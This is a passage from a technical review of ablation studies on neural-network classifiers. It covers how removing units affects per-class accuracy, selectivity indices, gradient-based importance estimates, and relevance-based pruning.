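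The excess over the sum of the single-removal losses was largest for units 4 and 16. Removing units 12 and 19 together made the network misclassify more than half of the 6s that it had classified correctly after either single removal. For units 5 and 10, the extra errors were on groups of similar-looking 1s and 3s, which suggests that each unit could compensate for the loss of the other on particular ways of writing these digits. Removing units 5 and 10 together also raised accuracy on 5s by 5.2 points, more than the sum of the gains from the single removals (3.1 and 0.5 points).

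If removing two units together hurts accuracy more than the single removals add up to, that does not prove the units carry the same information. Removing B and C together lowered the score for "7" by exactly the sum of the single effects, yet only the joint removal changed the answer. B and C could be detecting completely different strokes, and they back each other up only because the remaining evidence is enough to keep the answer when one of them is removed.

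Measuring the scores as well as the accuracy helps distinguish these cases. If removing both units also lowers the score by more than the sum of the separate drops, the units interact in a later layer, as M and N did in the DeepLIFT example. A researcher can also check whether the two units are active on the same images.

Removing two units together can also do less damage than the sum of their separate removals, because that sum can count the same image twice. Units 12 and 19 both supported 1s, so the network misclassifies many of the same 1s when either unit is removed. Comparing overall totals for this pair would therefore understate its redundancy on other digits. The charts by Meyes and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the images that the network gets wrong only when both units are removed.

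#### Larger groups

Hobson (2022), in *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, explored how missing nodes affect toy networks. One network, with 20 hidden ReLU units, learned to classify points as inside or outside a circle. Four units pushed every point towards "inside", and each of the others ruled out points beyond one edge of the circle.

| Chance of keeping each unit | Average loss |
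|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12 |
| 75% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.88 |
| 25% | 1.03 |

The effects vary widely around the averages. Removing one particular unit raised the loss only from 0.117 to 0.119. Surprisingly, if the network did well with one half of its units, it usually did well with the other half too. The suggested reason is that when one set of units covers all sides of the circle evenly, the remaining units do too, whereas removing every unit on one side would unbalance both sets. A digit network has ten classes to balance instead of two, but the damage from removing a group of units could likewise depend on whether they support the same class or competing ones.

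#### How training changes the damage

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, define a unit's vulnerability in terms of the information about the correct class that would be lost with it:

$$I(X_j;\,Y\mid X_{-j})$$

Here *X_j* is the unit's activation, *Y* is the class and *X_−j* is the activations of all the other units in the layer. If three units are exact copies, each has a vulnerability of zero. If the class depends on whether an odd number of units are active, every unit is essential, although none is informative by itself. Information can also survive the removal of any single unit when no unit has a copy, if any two of three units together provide it but none does alone.

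One experiment used fully connected MNIST networks with an accuracy of 95.5% and removed each neuron in three layers of five neurons by setting it to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.8% to 16.9%, depending on the layer. Removing more vulnerable neurons tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.72 over all three layers.

They then trained new networks the same way but silenced one randomly chosen neuron in a layer at every step. Removing a neuron from that layer now lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, and the intact network was about as accurate as before. This training built in redundancy and, like the weight penalties described earlier, changed how much any one unit mattered.

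Dropout, which silences random units during training, may protect a network only up to the share of units silenced. Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected MNIST networks with 10%, 20% or 30% of units silenced at random. The networks lost little accuracy on their training images until the share of units removed exceeded the share silenced in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the correct ones. A network that memorises can withstand dropout by making just enough copies of each piece of information.

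### Which layers matter for which classes?

In 2020, Meyes and colleagues moved from single units to whole layers of the convolutional example network. They also added a third copy of the network, trained to 95.3% accuracy on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten characters from classical Japanese texts. All three copies withstood the loss of a small share of a layer's units, so in the main experiment they removed half of one layer's units at a time. They repeated this with 100 random selections and averaged the change in accuracy for each class.

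On MNIST, removing units impaired classification of 7s the most and 3s the least. For 2s and 7s, the damage came mainly from removing units in the third convolutional layer, while 1s, 8s and 9s depended more evenly on all three layers. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network uses more of its capacity for 7s, or that it represents 3s more redundantly. Both explanations predict more damage to 7s, so average results from removing random halves of the units can't distinguish them. Removing units singly and then in pairs would be more informative. If 3s are represented redundantly, removing both units in a pair should, for many pairs, impair classification of 3s by more than the sum of the two single effects.

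The differences between classes could be much larger on the Japanese characters. In one network with half its first layer removed, one class lost 30.9 points and another only 0.4. Classes that the intact network classified less accurately tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of 0.60 on Kuzushiji-MNIST, 0.48 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.26 on MNIST. With only ten classes in each dataset, none of these correlations is statistically significant.

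To measure how specific a removal is to one class, Meyes and colleagues use ablation effect selectivity:

$$\mathrm{AES}=\frac{\Delta_{\max}-\Delta_{\text{others}}}{\Delta_{\max}+\Delta_{\text{others}}}$$

where Δ_max is the change in accuracy for the most affected class and Δ_others the average change for the other nine. If a removal costs one class 40 points and the others 10 on average, the value is 30/50, or 0.6. If it affects all classes equally, the value is zero.

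The measure has two weaknesses. It ignores the size of the effect, so a removal that lowers accuracy on one digit by 0.1 points and leaves the others unchanged scores 1, the highest value for a purely harmful removal, even though only one test image has changed. It can also rise well above 1 when some classes improve. If one class loses 3 points and the others gain 2 on average, the value is (3 + 2)/(3 − 2) = 5. Meyes and colleagues rescaled the positive and negative values separately to run from 0 to 1, but a single extreme value would then make all the others look small. Reporting the change in accuracy for each of the ten digits avoids both problems and takes little more space.

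On Fashion-MNIST, almost three times as many neurons had their most specific effect on trousers as on pullovers. Removing any neuron in the trouser group lowered accuracy on trousers, but removing a few of those in the pullover group raised accuracy on pullovers. Each position of a filter counts as a separate neuron, so these counts need some caution.

Findings about which layers matter most don't transfer easily between networks. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed filters at random from AlexNet. Removing 30% of the filters in the first convolutional layer reduced the network's performance by over 70%, and removing half reduced it by over 95%. In the four later convolutional layers, performance fell roughly in proportion to the number of filters removed. In VGG-19, however, Meyes and colleagues (2019) found that two deeper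 layers mattered most. They removed groups of similar filters, which should do more damage than removing filters at random if similar filters can compensate for each other's removal.

Removing individual connections did less harm than removing filters. When Cheney and colleagues deleted half of the connections into any of AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, performance fell by less than 10.5%. They suggest that a filter can still detect much of its pattern with half of its inputs, whereas removing the filter loses the whole pattern.

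### An accuracy index for each filter and class

Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, turned these measurements into an index of importance, called classification accuracy reduction (CAR). For filter *i*, the overall index and the index for class *c* are

$$\mathrm{CAR}(i)=A-A_{-i},\qquad \mathrm{CAR}^{c}(i)=A^{c}-A^{c}_{-i}$$

where *A* is the accuracy of the intact network and *A*₋ᵢ its accuracy without the filter. A positive value means that the network did better with the filter, and a negative value means that it did better without it. Applied to the 2019 digit network, the index for unit 3 would be 25.4 overall and −5.7 for the digit 5.

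When all classes have the same number of test images, the overall index is the average of the class indices. An overall value near zero can therefore mean that a filter does nothing, or that it helps some classes and harms others by the same amount.

Abbasi-Asl and Yu used the overall index to decide which filters to prune. They removed the filter with the lowest index, recalculated the index for the rest and repeated the process. Recalculating is essential when filters are redundant. In the first section's example, units B and C both have an index of zero on the image, so calculating the index only once would make both seem safe to remove. After B is removed, C's index rises and the procedure keeps it.

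This procedure removed 102 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's second layer, while accuracy fell from 57% to 54%. Abbasi-Asl and Yu had sorted the filters into 30 groups by eye, according to the image patches that activated them most strongly. The procedure tended to leave at least one filter in each group. Of the first 20 filters removed from each layer, 17 responded to colour in the first layer and 14 in the second. The overall loss was small, but after pruning any one layer, between 51% and 63% of the 1,000 classes lost more than 3% in accuracy.

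The class index also gave plausible descriptions of fifth-layer filters. One filter responded to smooth elliptical curves, and removing it did the most harm to classes such as arch bridges and soup bowls. Another mattered most for long objects such as oboes and banjos.

These examples come from three of the most important filters in the layer, and the lists for weaker filters may be less reliable. The standard ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points. With 1,000 classes, some will appear at the top of a filter's list by chance. The index is better suited to MNIST, which has about twenty times as many test images per class and only ten classes. A researcher could test the index's stability by calculating it separately on two halves of the test set.

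### What retraining recovers

In all these experiments, the remaining weights stayed fixed after removal. Retraining the network reverses much of the damage. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from each of the two VGG-19 layers that mattered most, then retrained the network while keeping the layers nearer the input fixed. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class has one of the network's five highest scores.

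After one pass of retraining on the 1.2 million training images, the network was within one point of its original accuracy. In one layer, the initial drop in accuracy had varied by up to 30 points depending on which filters were removed, but this made no clear difference to the recovery. Removal and retraining were then alternated until about 80% of the filters in a layer were gone, and the network still came within four points of its original accuracy.

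Recovery was less complete in AlexNet. Abbasi-Asl and Yu report that after half of the filters in one convolutional layer were removed and the network was retrained, its accuracy was 50% to 52%, compared with 57% for the intact network.

Removing a unit without retraining measures how much the trained network relies on that unit. If the network is then retrained, the result measures how well the remaining units can do the task, including anything they learn during retraining. The digit network lost 44.5 points when unit 12 was removed. If retraining recovered all of them, that would show that a similar network could do as well with 19 units in that layer, not that unit 12 was unimportant to the original network.

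The damage before retraining can also exaggerate how much information a network has lost. Gutknecht and colleagues explain that other units may still hold the information, but the fixed weights in later layers may not be set up to use it. The Japanese character network gives some evidence of this. After Meyes and colleagues removed half of its first layer, images of the same class stayed about as close together in the later hidden layers as before, and the classes became noticeably more mixed only in the output layer. This evidence is rough because the comparison used two-dimensional maps of the activations, which can distort distances.

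A researcher can test whether a removed unit's information is still present in the network by rebuilding the unit from its neighbours, without changing any weights. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) did this in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* for channels in three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100. They removed 2,720 channels one at a time. Among the removals that raised the loss by more than 0.001, replacing the missing channel with an estimate from eight others in its layer reduced the damage in 84.3% of cases, and the median recovery was 68.7%.

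Much of the missing information was therefore still in the layer, but in a form that the later layers weren't using. Retraining can't establish this, because the remaining units may learn something new. Safaai and colleagues also found that the recovery correlated more strongly with how well the other channels could predict the missing one (rank correlation 0.42) than with how much the missing channel revealed about the network's preference for the correct class (0.23).

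Another way to find out whether a network needed certain units is to train it without them. Hobson compared pruning before and after training on a toy problem in which the classes form spirals. Removing a random half of the units in both hidden layers of a trained network, with the bias correction, often left large areas misclassified. Removing the units whose activations varied least did not visibly change the network's answers. When Hobson removed those same units before training, the result was similar but not identical, and many of the remaining weights ended up close to their values in the network pruned after training.

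This suggests that some units contributed little to the solution at any stage, like the four dispensable units in the digit network. However, a unit with low variation can still matter because later layers can amplify small changes, as in the recurrent network described in the first section.

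## Are the units that respond to one class the ones that matter for it?

A digit classifier may contain a unit that responds strongly to 7s and hardly at all to other digits. Experiments since 2018 have given conflicting results on whether removing such a unit makes the network worse at recognising the class it responds to, largely because they measured different kinds of damage and compared different sets of units.

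### The selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues measure class selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience:

$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average activation over all the other classes. For a convolutional channel, "activation" means the channel's average over positions.

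Suppose a network classifies images as either 1s or 7s, and a unit's mean activation is 6 for images of 7s and 2 for images of 1s. Its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that averages 4 on both digits has a selectivity of 0, and one that is active only on 7s has a selectivity of 1.

The index depends only on the ratio of the two averages, so a unit that averages 0.06 and 0.02 also scores 0.5. The unit's outgoing weights don't affect the index either. In the first section's example, unit D has the highest possible selectivity but adds only 0.1 to the score for "7". Unit E is the only unit whose removal alone changes the answer, but its selectivity is about 0.07, assuming 7 is the digit that activates it most.

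With ten digits, the index favours units that single out one of them.

| Unit's average activation | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| 4 on one digit, 0 on the other nine | 1 |
| 4 on five digits, 0 on the other five | 0.38 |
| 4 on nine digits, 0 on the last one | 0.06 |

The second unit divides the digits cleanly into two groups, and the third could rule out a digit, like the "not-a-0" detectors in the sparse network described earlier. Both are informative, but the third scores as almost unselective on the index. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of information, so they repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, and got similar results.

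Selectivity is an appealing guide to which unit to remove because a single pass over the test images gives it for every hidden unit, whereas removal takes a separate pass for each one. Selectivity also seems to explain what a unit is for.

A ReLU unit with a selectivity index of exactly 1 outputs zero on every test image of the other classes, so setting it to zero can't change the network's answer on any of those images. Any loss of accuracy is therefore limited to the class the unit responds to, but the index doesn't measure how large that loss will be.

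### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity with the effect of removing it in fully connected MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, 11-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero, treating a whole channel as one unit, and measured the change in test loss over all classes.

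On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

"On the importance of single directions for generalization" suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network. Batch normalisation offered some indirect support, since it lowered the selectivity of channels in the paper's CIFAR-10 networks, and networks trained with it withstood the removal of channels much better. The paper warned that explaining a network through its most selective units could be misleading.

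### Damage to a single class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that a specialised unit's effect should not be judged by overall performance. They studied AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places, a dataset of scene photographs in 365 classes.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

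These results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over the classes. With 365 classes, a fall of 0.2 points in overall accuracy means the changes in the individual classes add up to a loss of about 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those. In a ten-digit network, a loss of 23 points on one digit would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is much easier to notice.

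Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the earlier finding. In the Places AlexNet, removing more selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to accuracy on the worst-affected class. Selectivity was therefore a reasonable guide only to the damage to that class.

With 365 classes, some large drops could be due to chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, each a mixture of many units in the layer. The worst-hit class lost less than it did when they removed single units, so searching through many classes doesn't fully explain the specialisation of units.

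Their experiment on groups of units is weaker evidence for selectivity. For each class, they removed units from the last convolutional layer one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class the most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random units made almost no difference. This shows that accuracy on a class can depend heavily on a small group of units. But they chose the units by how much accuracy fell, so the experiment doesn't show that removing the ten most selective units would have the same effect.

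#### Which class suffers?

The class a unit responds to most need not be the one whose accuracy drops most when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the most affected class from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. They trained it on units from three copies of the Places AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. It was right for 38% of the test units, far more than guessing would achieve.

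Units can also matter for classes that merely share something with what they detect. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network in which some units respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or words. Removing the face units most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of ImageNet classes whose pictures often contain people, such as seat belts and cradles. Removing the word units impaired recognition of padlocks and dust jackets, but also insects. The experimenters used one set of images to find the most affected classes and another to measure the effect, so chance cannot easily explain these results.

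Training partly determines how concentrated the damage is. When Zhou and colleagues randomly silenced half of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer during training, removing any single channel from that layer did much less harm to the class it affected most. The layer below became more specialised, apparently in compensation.

### Comparing units across layers

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found another reason for the conflicting results. Units in later layers tend to be more selective, but removing them tends to do less damage. Ranking all of a network's units together can therefore hide or reverse a relationship between selectivity and damage that exists within each layer.

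This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group changes when the groups are combined. The following numbers are invented.

| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Q | 1 | 0.2 | 8 |
| R | 1 | 0.3 | 10 |
| S | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| T | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| U | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |

Within each layer, more selective units always matter more. Across all six units, however, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance is −0.54. The three least selective units make up the whole first layer, so removing them would leave the second layer with no input.

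Amjad and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, and the CIFAR-10 network had four hidden layers of 250 or 500. They averaged the results over 50 random starts for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. Removing a single unit often has little effect in a redundant network, so they removed units cumulatively, setting them to zero in order of rank.

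They ranked units by mutual information and by a different selectivity measure, called Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity:

$$\max_{y}\sum_{t}P(t\mid y)\,\log_2\frac{P(t\mid y)}{P(t)}$$

Here *y* is a class and *t* is whether the ReLU unit is on or off. The measure is high if the unit's behaviour on some class differs greatly from its usual behaviour. With ten equally common digits, a unit that is on only for 7s scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A unit that is off only for 0s gets the same score, although it would be almost unselective by the index of Morcos and colleagues.

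When Amjad and colleagues ranked the units of both hidden layers of the MNIST network together, removing those with the lowest mutual information did more damage than removing units at random. The extra damage was slight in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in those trained with dropout. In the dropout networks, most first-layer units had less mutual information than any second-layer unit, so the procedure removed almost the entire first layer before reaching the second. Removing the units with the lowest KL selectivity did slightly less damage than random removal on MNIST, but not on Fashion-MNIST.

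Within a single layer of ReLU units, removing the units ranked highest by either measure did more damage than random removal, and removing the lowest-ranked units usually did less. There were exceptions, such as the second layer of the Fashion-MNIST network, where removing the units with the lowest KL selectivity did more damage than random removal.

Part of this success comes from identifying inactive units. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 units were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify images, and removing all the others had almost no effect. Any measure that gives inactive units a score of zero would pass this test, even if it could not rank the active units.

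Simpson's paradox also can't account for all of the earlier results, because Morcos and colleagues had checked each layer of their convolutional networks separately. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. These networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found that the relationship within layers was less clear in networks trained that way or with sigmoid units. Amjad and colleagues also removed units cumulatively rather than singly and tested no convolutional networks. So selectivity within a layer is a plausible guide for a small convolutional ReLU network without batch normalisation, such as the example digit network, but these experiments did not test it on one.

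#### What other units know

Selectivity is measured one unit at a time, so it can't show whether other units carry the same information. Two identical detectors of 7s would both rank highly, although the network may need only one. Amjad and colleagues point out that the top-ranked units might all detect the same easy class. Keeping only those units would leave a network that recognised one digit and confused the rest.

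The MNIST experiment by Gutknecht and colleagues supports this explanation. Their vulnerability measure excludes information that other units can supply, and its rank correlation with the loss of accuracy was 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 within the three layers they tested. The variation in a neuron's activation across images correlated with that loss much less consistently, at 0.40, −0.25 and 0.20. The experiment did not test class selectivity, and its tanh neurons were active on almost every image, which may have made simple activation measures less useful.

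### Training networks to be less selective

Removing units from a finished network can't show whether it needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{SI}}$$

The last term is the average selectivity of the channels in the convolutional layers. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective for the network to classify anything. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

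| 18-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| α = −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| α = −3 | 0.12 | About the same as ordinary training |

Penalising selectivity moderately improved accuracy by two points, and cutting selectivity to a third did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell below its ordinary level only when selectivity dropped to about 0.1 or less. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

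Reducing selectivity did not improve the accuracy of a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. However, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce its selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of roughly two points. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that a follow-up study found less selective networks more robust to naturally corrupted images.

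A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading each class detector over several channels, so that no single channel was selective but a weighted sum of them was. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective weighted sums. The maximum selectivity also fell as the penalty increased, so the networks had not simply spread the detectors across channels. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum barely changed. Information about each class was therefore still easy to extract near the output, even though individual channels were less selective.

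These experiments show that a convolutional classifier can work well without highly selective units. But the penalty produces a network with different weights throughout, so the experiments don't show whether an ordinary network would still work well without the selective units it already has.

### Reading out a class is different from using it

Another way to look for units that matter to a class is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the class from the activations of a group of units. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) compared probes with removing units in four ImageNet networks, using 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

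For each class, they sorted a layer's units by average activation on all images and by selectivity, which they defined as a unit's average activation on the class minus its average activation on other classes. They divided the units into 16 groups of equal size, from the least selective and least active to the most selective and most active. They then trained a probe on each group. Separately, they set each group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the classes.

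The probes worked best on groups of units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other classes. Removing the units that responded much less did not affect the network's ability to identify the class. Removing the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active did the most damage. Few other groups mattered in AlexNet and VGG16, but several did in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2. So the units that best allowed a probe to identify a class only partly overlapped with those the network needed to identify it.

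Activity probably matters because setting a weakly active unit to zero usually changes little, however selective the unit is. A probe can still use such a unit, because it learns its own weights and can amplify a weak signal that the network doesn't use.

Setting units to zero, like using a blank baseline, can also miss the importance of units that respond less to a class than to others. Removing a "not-a-0" unit that is off for every 0 cannot lower accuracy on 0s, although the network may start to mistake other digits for 0. Hayne and colleagues measured only how much worse the network did on images of each class after units were removed, so they may have underestimated the importance of these units.

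The damage varied greatly between layers and classes. Removing the most selective and most active group of units from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average. For "junco", a small bird, removing any one group from any layer moved the correct answer no more than 60 places, and the most important group was in the second-to-last layer.

### Tests from 2026

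Recent experiments have given mixed results. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identified 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz, and 22 specific to angry and happy speech, in a general-purpose audio model. Switching off either group affected its two classes more than switching off random neurons did. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) found that some neurons in an image-reconstruction model responded selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of noise, but that restoring their activity did not improve the reconstruction.

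The clearest success on image classifiers comes from research on unlearning, which means making a trained network forget a class. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) took an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and ranked the 512 channels of its last block by average activation on images of the unwanted class. They then weakened the incoming and outgoing weights of the highest-ranked channels. On CIFAR-10 they repeated this for up to 20 rounds, ranking the channels again each time. The ranking didn't compare the class with any others, but the top channels were strongly class-selective.

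| Average over five unwanted classes | Accuracy on the unwanted class | Accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, before | 93.3% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, after | 0% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100, before | 81.0% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, after | 0% | 76.6% |

This layer suits the method best, because the output units take each channel's average activation as direct input. In a vision transformer, where units affect the output less directly, choosing them by activation left the unwanted class almost intact, so Muizz and colleagues had to rank them by their contribution to the class score instead.

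Even in the ResNet, a linear probe on the last block's output could still distinguish the unwanted class from the others almost perfectly after the channels were weakened. Simply fixing the class's output score at zero gave equally good accuracy figures. A few steps of retraining on a handful of images restored much of the network's ability to recognise the class.

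## Do attribution scores pick out the units whose removal matters?

Selectivity depends only on when a unit is active. An attribution score also reflects how later layers use the activation, so it should be a better guide to which units matter when removed. For gradient-based scores, the connection to removal follows from calculus.

### From a gradient to a predicted fall

Suppose a researcher moves unit *k* from its activation *a_k* to a replacement value *r_k* and leaves the rest of its layer alone. If the target *s* kept its current slope throughout the move, it would fall by

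$$s(a_k)-s(r_k)\approx(a_k-r_k)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_k}$$

The first-order, or straight-line, estimate of the effect of replacing a unit's activation is the gradient times the difference between the activation and its replacement. If the replacement is zero, this is activation times gradient, which in a ReLU network without biases equals the relevance under LRP's basic rule. If the replacement is the unit's mean, it is the gradient times the activation's difference from that mean. The estimate for a convolutional channel is the sum over all positions. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every hidden unit on an image.

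For a class score, the estimate is exact in the last hidden layer. In earlier layers of a ReLU network, it is exact if no later unit switches on or off as the unit's activation changes and every max-pooling block keeps selecting the same input.

In the LRP section's example, a later unit does switch off when unit P is set to zero. P has an activation of 1 and a slope of 0.4, so the estimated fall in the score is 0.4. The score does fall at this rate as P drops from 1 to ⅔, going from 0.80 to 0.67. Unit V then switches off, so P then only inhibits U, and the score rises back to 0.80 as P reaches zero. The true effect of setting P to zero is therefore zero. If P were instead replaced with a mean of 0.8, V would stay on and the estimated fall of 0.08 would be exact.

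The accuracy of a first-order estimate also depends on whether the target is the difference between two class scores or the loss. Suppose "7" leads "1" by 7 points, no other digit is close, and a unit in the last hidden layer contributes 10 points to the difference. Removing the unit puts "1" ahead by 3, exactly matching the estimate for the difference. The usual training loss rises from about 0.001 to 3.05, but the first-order estimate of the rise is only 0.009 because the loss has such a shallow slope at the starting point. Digit networks are confident about most images, so estimates based on the loss will often be far too small.

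### Estimates and measured removals

Much of the evidence comes from pruning, where the target usually is the loss. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the common version for a channel with activations *Y_ij* at *N* positions:

$$\Theta=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{ij}}\,Y_{ij}\right|$$

Pruning researchers call this the Taylor criterion. Dividing by the number of positions, *N*, doesn't affect the ranking within a layer, but the effect of removing a channel depends on the sum. In the example network, a pooled channel has 196 positions in the first layer and 9 in the third, so the average would understate the importance of first-layer channels relative to third-layer ones.

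*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) compared several rankings with an "oracle", which ranks channels by the measured effect of removing each one. After rescaling within each layer, the Taylor criterion had the highest rank correlation with the oracle, ahead of weight size and activation. A method that uses second derivatives did better than the Taylor criterion without rescaling, and also on ImageNet. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found very high correlations with the oracle for a small LeNet and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Second derivatives helped only slightly in these networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues similarly found a correlation of 0.92 in GoogLeNet between activation times gradient and the effect of removing one filter.

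A unit's score over many images depends on whether the researcher multiplies activation by slope before or after averaging. Suppose a unit has activation 2 and slope +1 on half the images, and activation 0 and slope −1 on the rest. Its average activation is 1 and its average slope is 0, so multiplying the averages gives 0. Multiplying on each image and then averaging gives the correct estimate, +1. The difference is the covariance between activation and slope. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measured this covariance term for learned features in four language models. It was larger than the term based on the mean activation in 17% to 52% of cases, and including it reversed the sign of the estimate in 4% to 26%. Gradient-based estimates also matched the sign of the measured effect far more often than probe-based estimates did.

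Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, used the mean-replacement version on DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For each of 100 classes, Zhang selected the 50 units in the last block with the largest values of

$$\left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_u}\,(h_u-\bar h_u)\right|$$

where *z_c* is the class score, *h_u* the unit's activation and *h̄_u* its mean. The selected units separated their class from others fairly well, averaging 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Taking the absolute value mixes units that support the class with units that oppose it, so this selection suits a study of which units are involved but not a prediction of whether removal will help or hurt the class.

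### Units that back each other up

A unit's gradient is computed with all the other units in place, so it can't show whether another unit would compensate if the first were removed, as with B and C in the first section's example.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a similar problem in transformers trained on sorting and reversal tasks. In the sorting networks, removing a single component whose gradient score overstated its importance lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, but removing all such components together lowered it by 43.8 points. The paper describes the joint loss as 14 times what the single removals predict, but 14 is the ratio of the joint loss to the average single loss, not to the sum of the single losses. In the reversal networks, removing the overrated components lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, while removing the underrated ones lowered it by 36.4.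 Both figures varied widely between training runs.

### Pruning by relevance

In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) tested whether LRP relevance could identify filters that a network can do without. They used the positive-only rule in every layer and summed each channel's relevance over its positions. For each image, they set the starting relevance at the correct class to 1 instead of the class score, so that every image counted equally regardless of the network's confidence. They then removed the 5% of filters with the lowest relevance, recalculated the relevance scores and repeated.

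They applied this to AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, and compared relevance with weight size, gradient size and the Taylor criterion. In the first experiment, they adapted the networks to smaller datasets and retrained them after each round of removal. The table gives the test accuracy.

| Network and dataset | Filters removed | Before pruning | Relevance | Weight size | Taylor | Gradient |
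|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.6% | 84.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 82.7% |
| VGG16, Event 8 | 55% | 96.0% | 93.3% | 90.2% | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| VGG16, Cats & Dogs | 60% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| VGG16, Oxford Flower 102 | 70% | 82.3% | 74.6% | 71.8% | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.0% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-50, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.3% | 85.4% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 78.7% |
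| ResNet-50, Event 8 | 55% | 96.2% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50, Cats & Dogs | 60% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 93.1% |

Relevance did best in every row, but on VGG16 its lead over the next-best criterion was at most 2.5 points, and on CIFAR-10 it was negligible. Retraining narrows such gaps because the remaining filters can learn to replace useful ones that a poor criterion removed.

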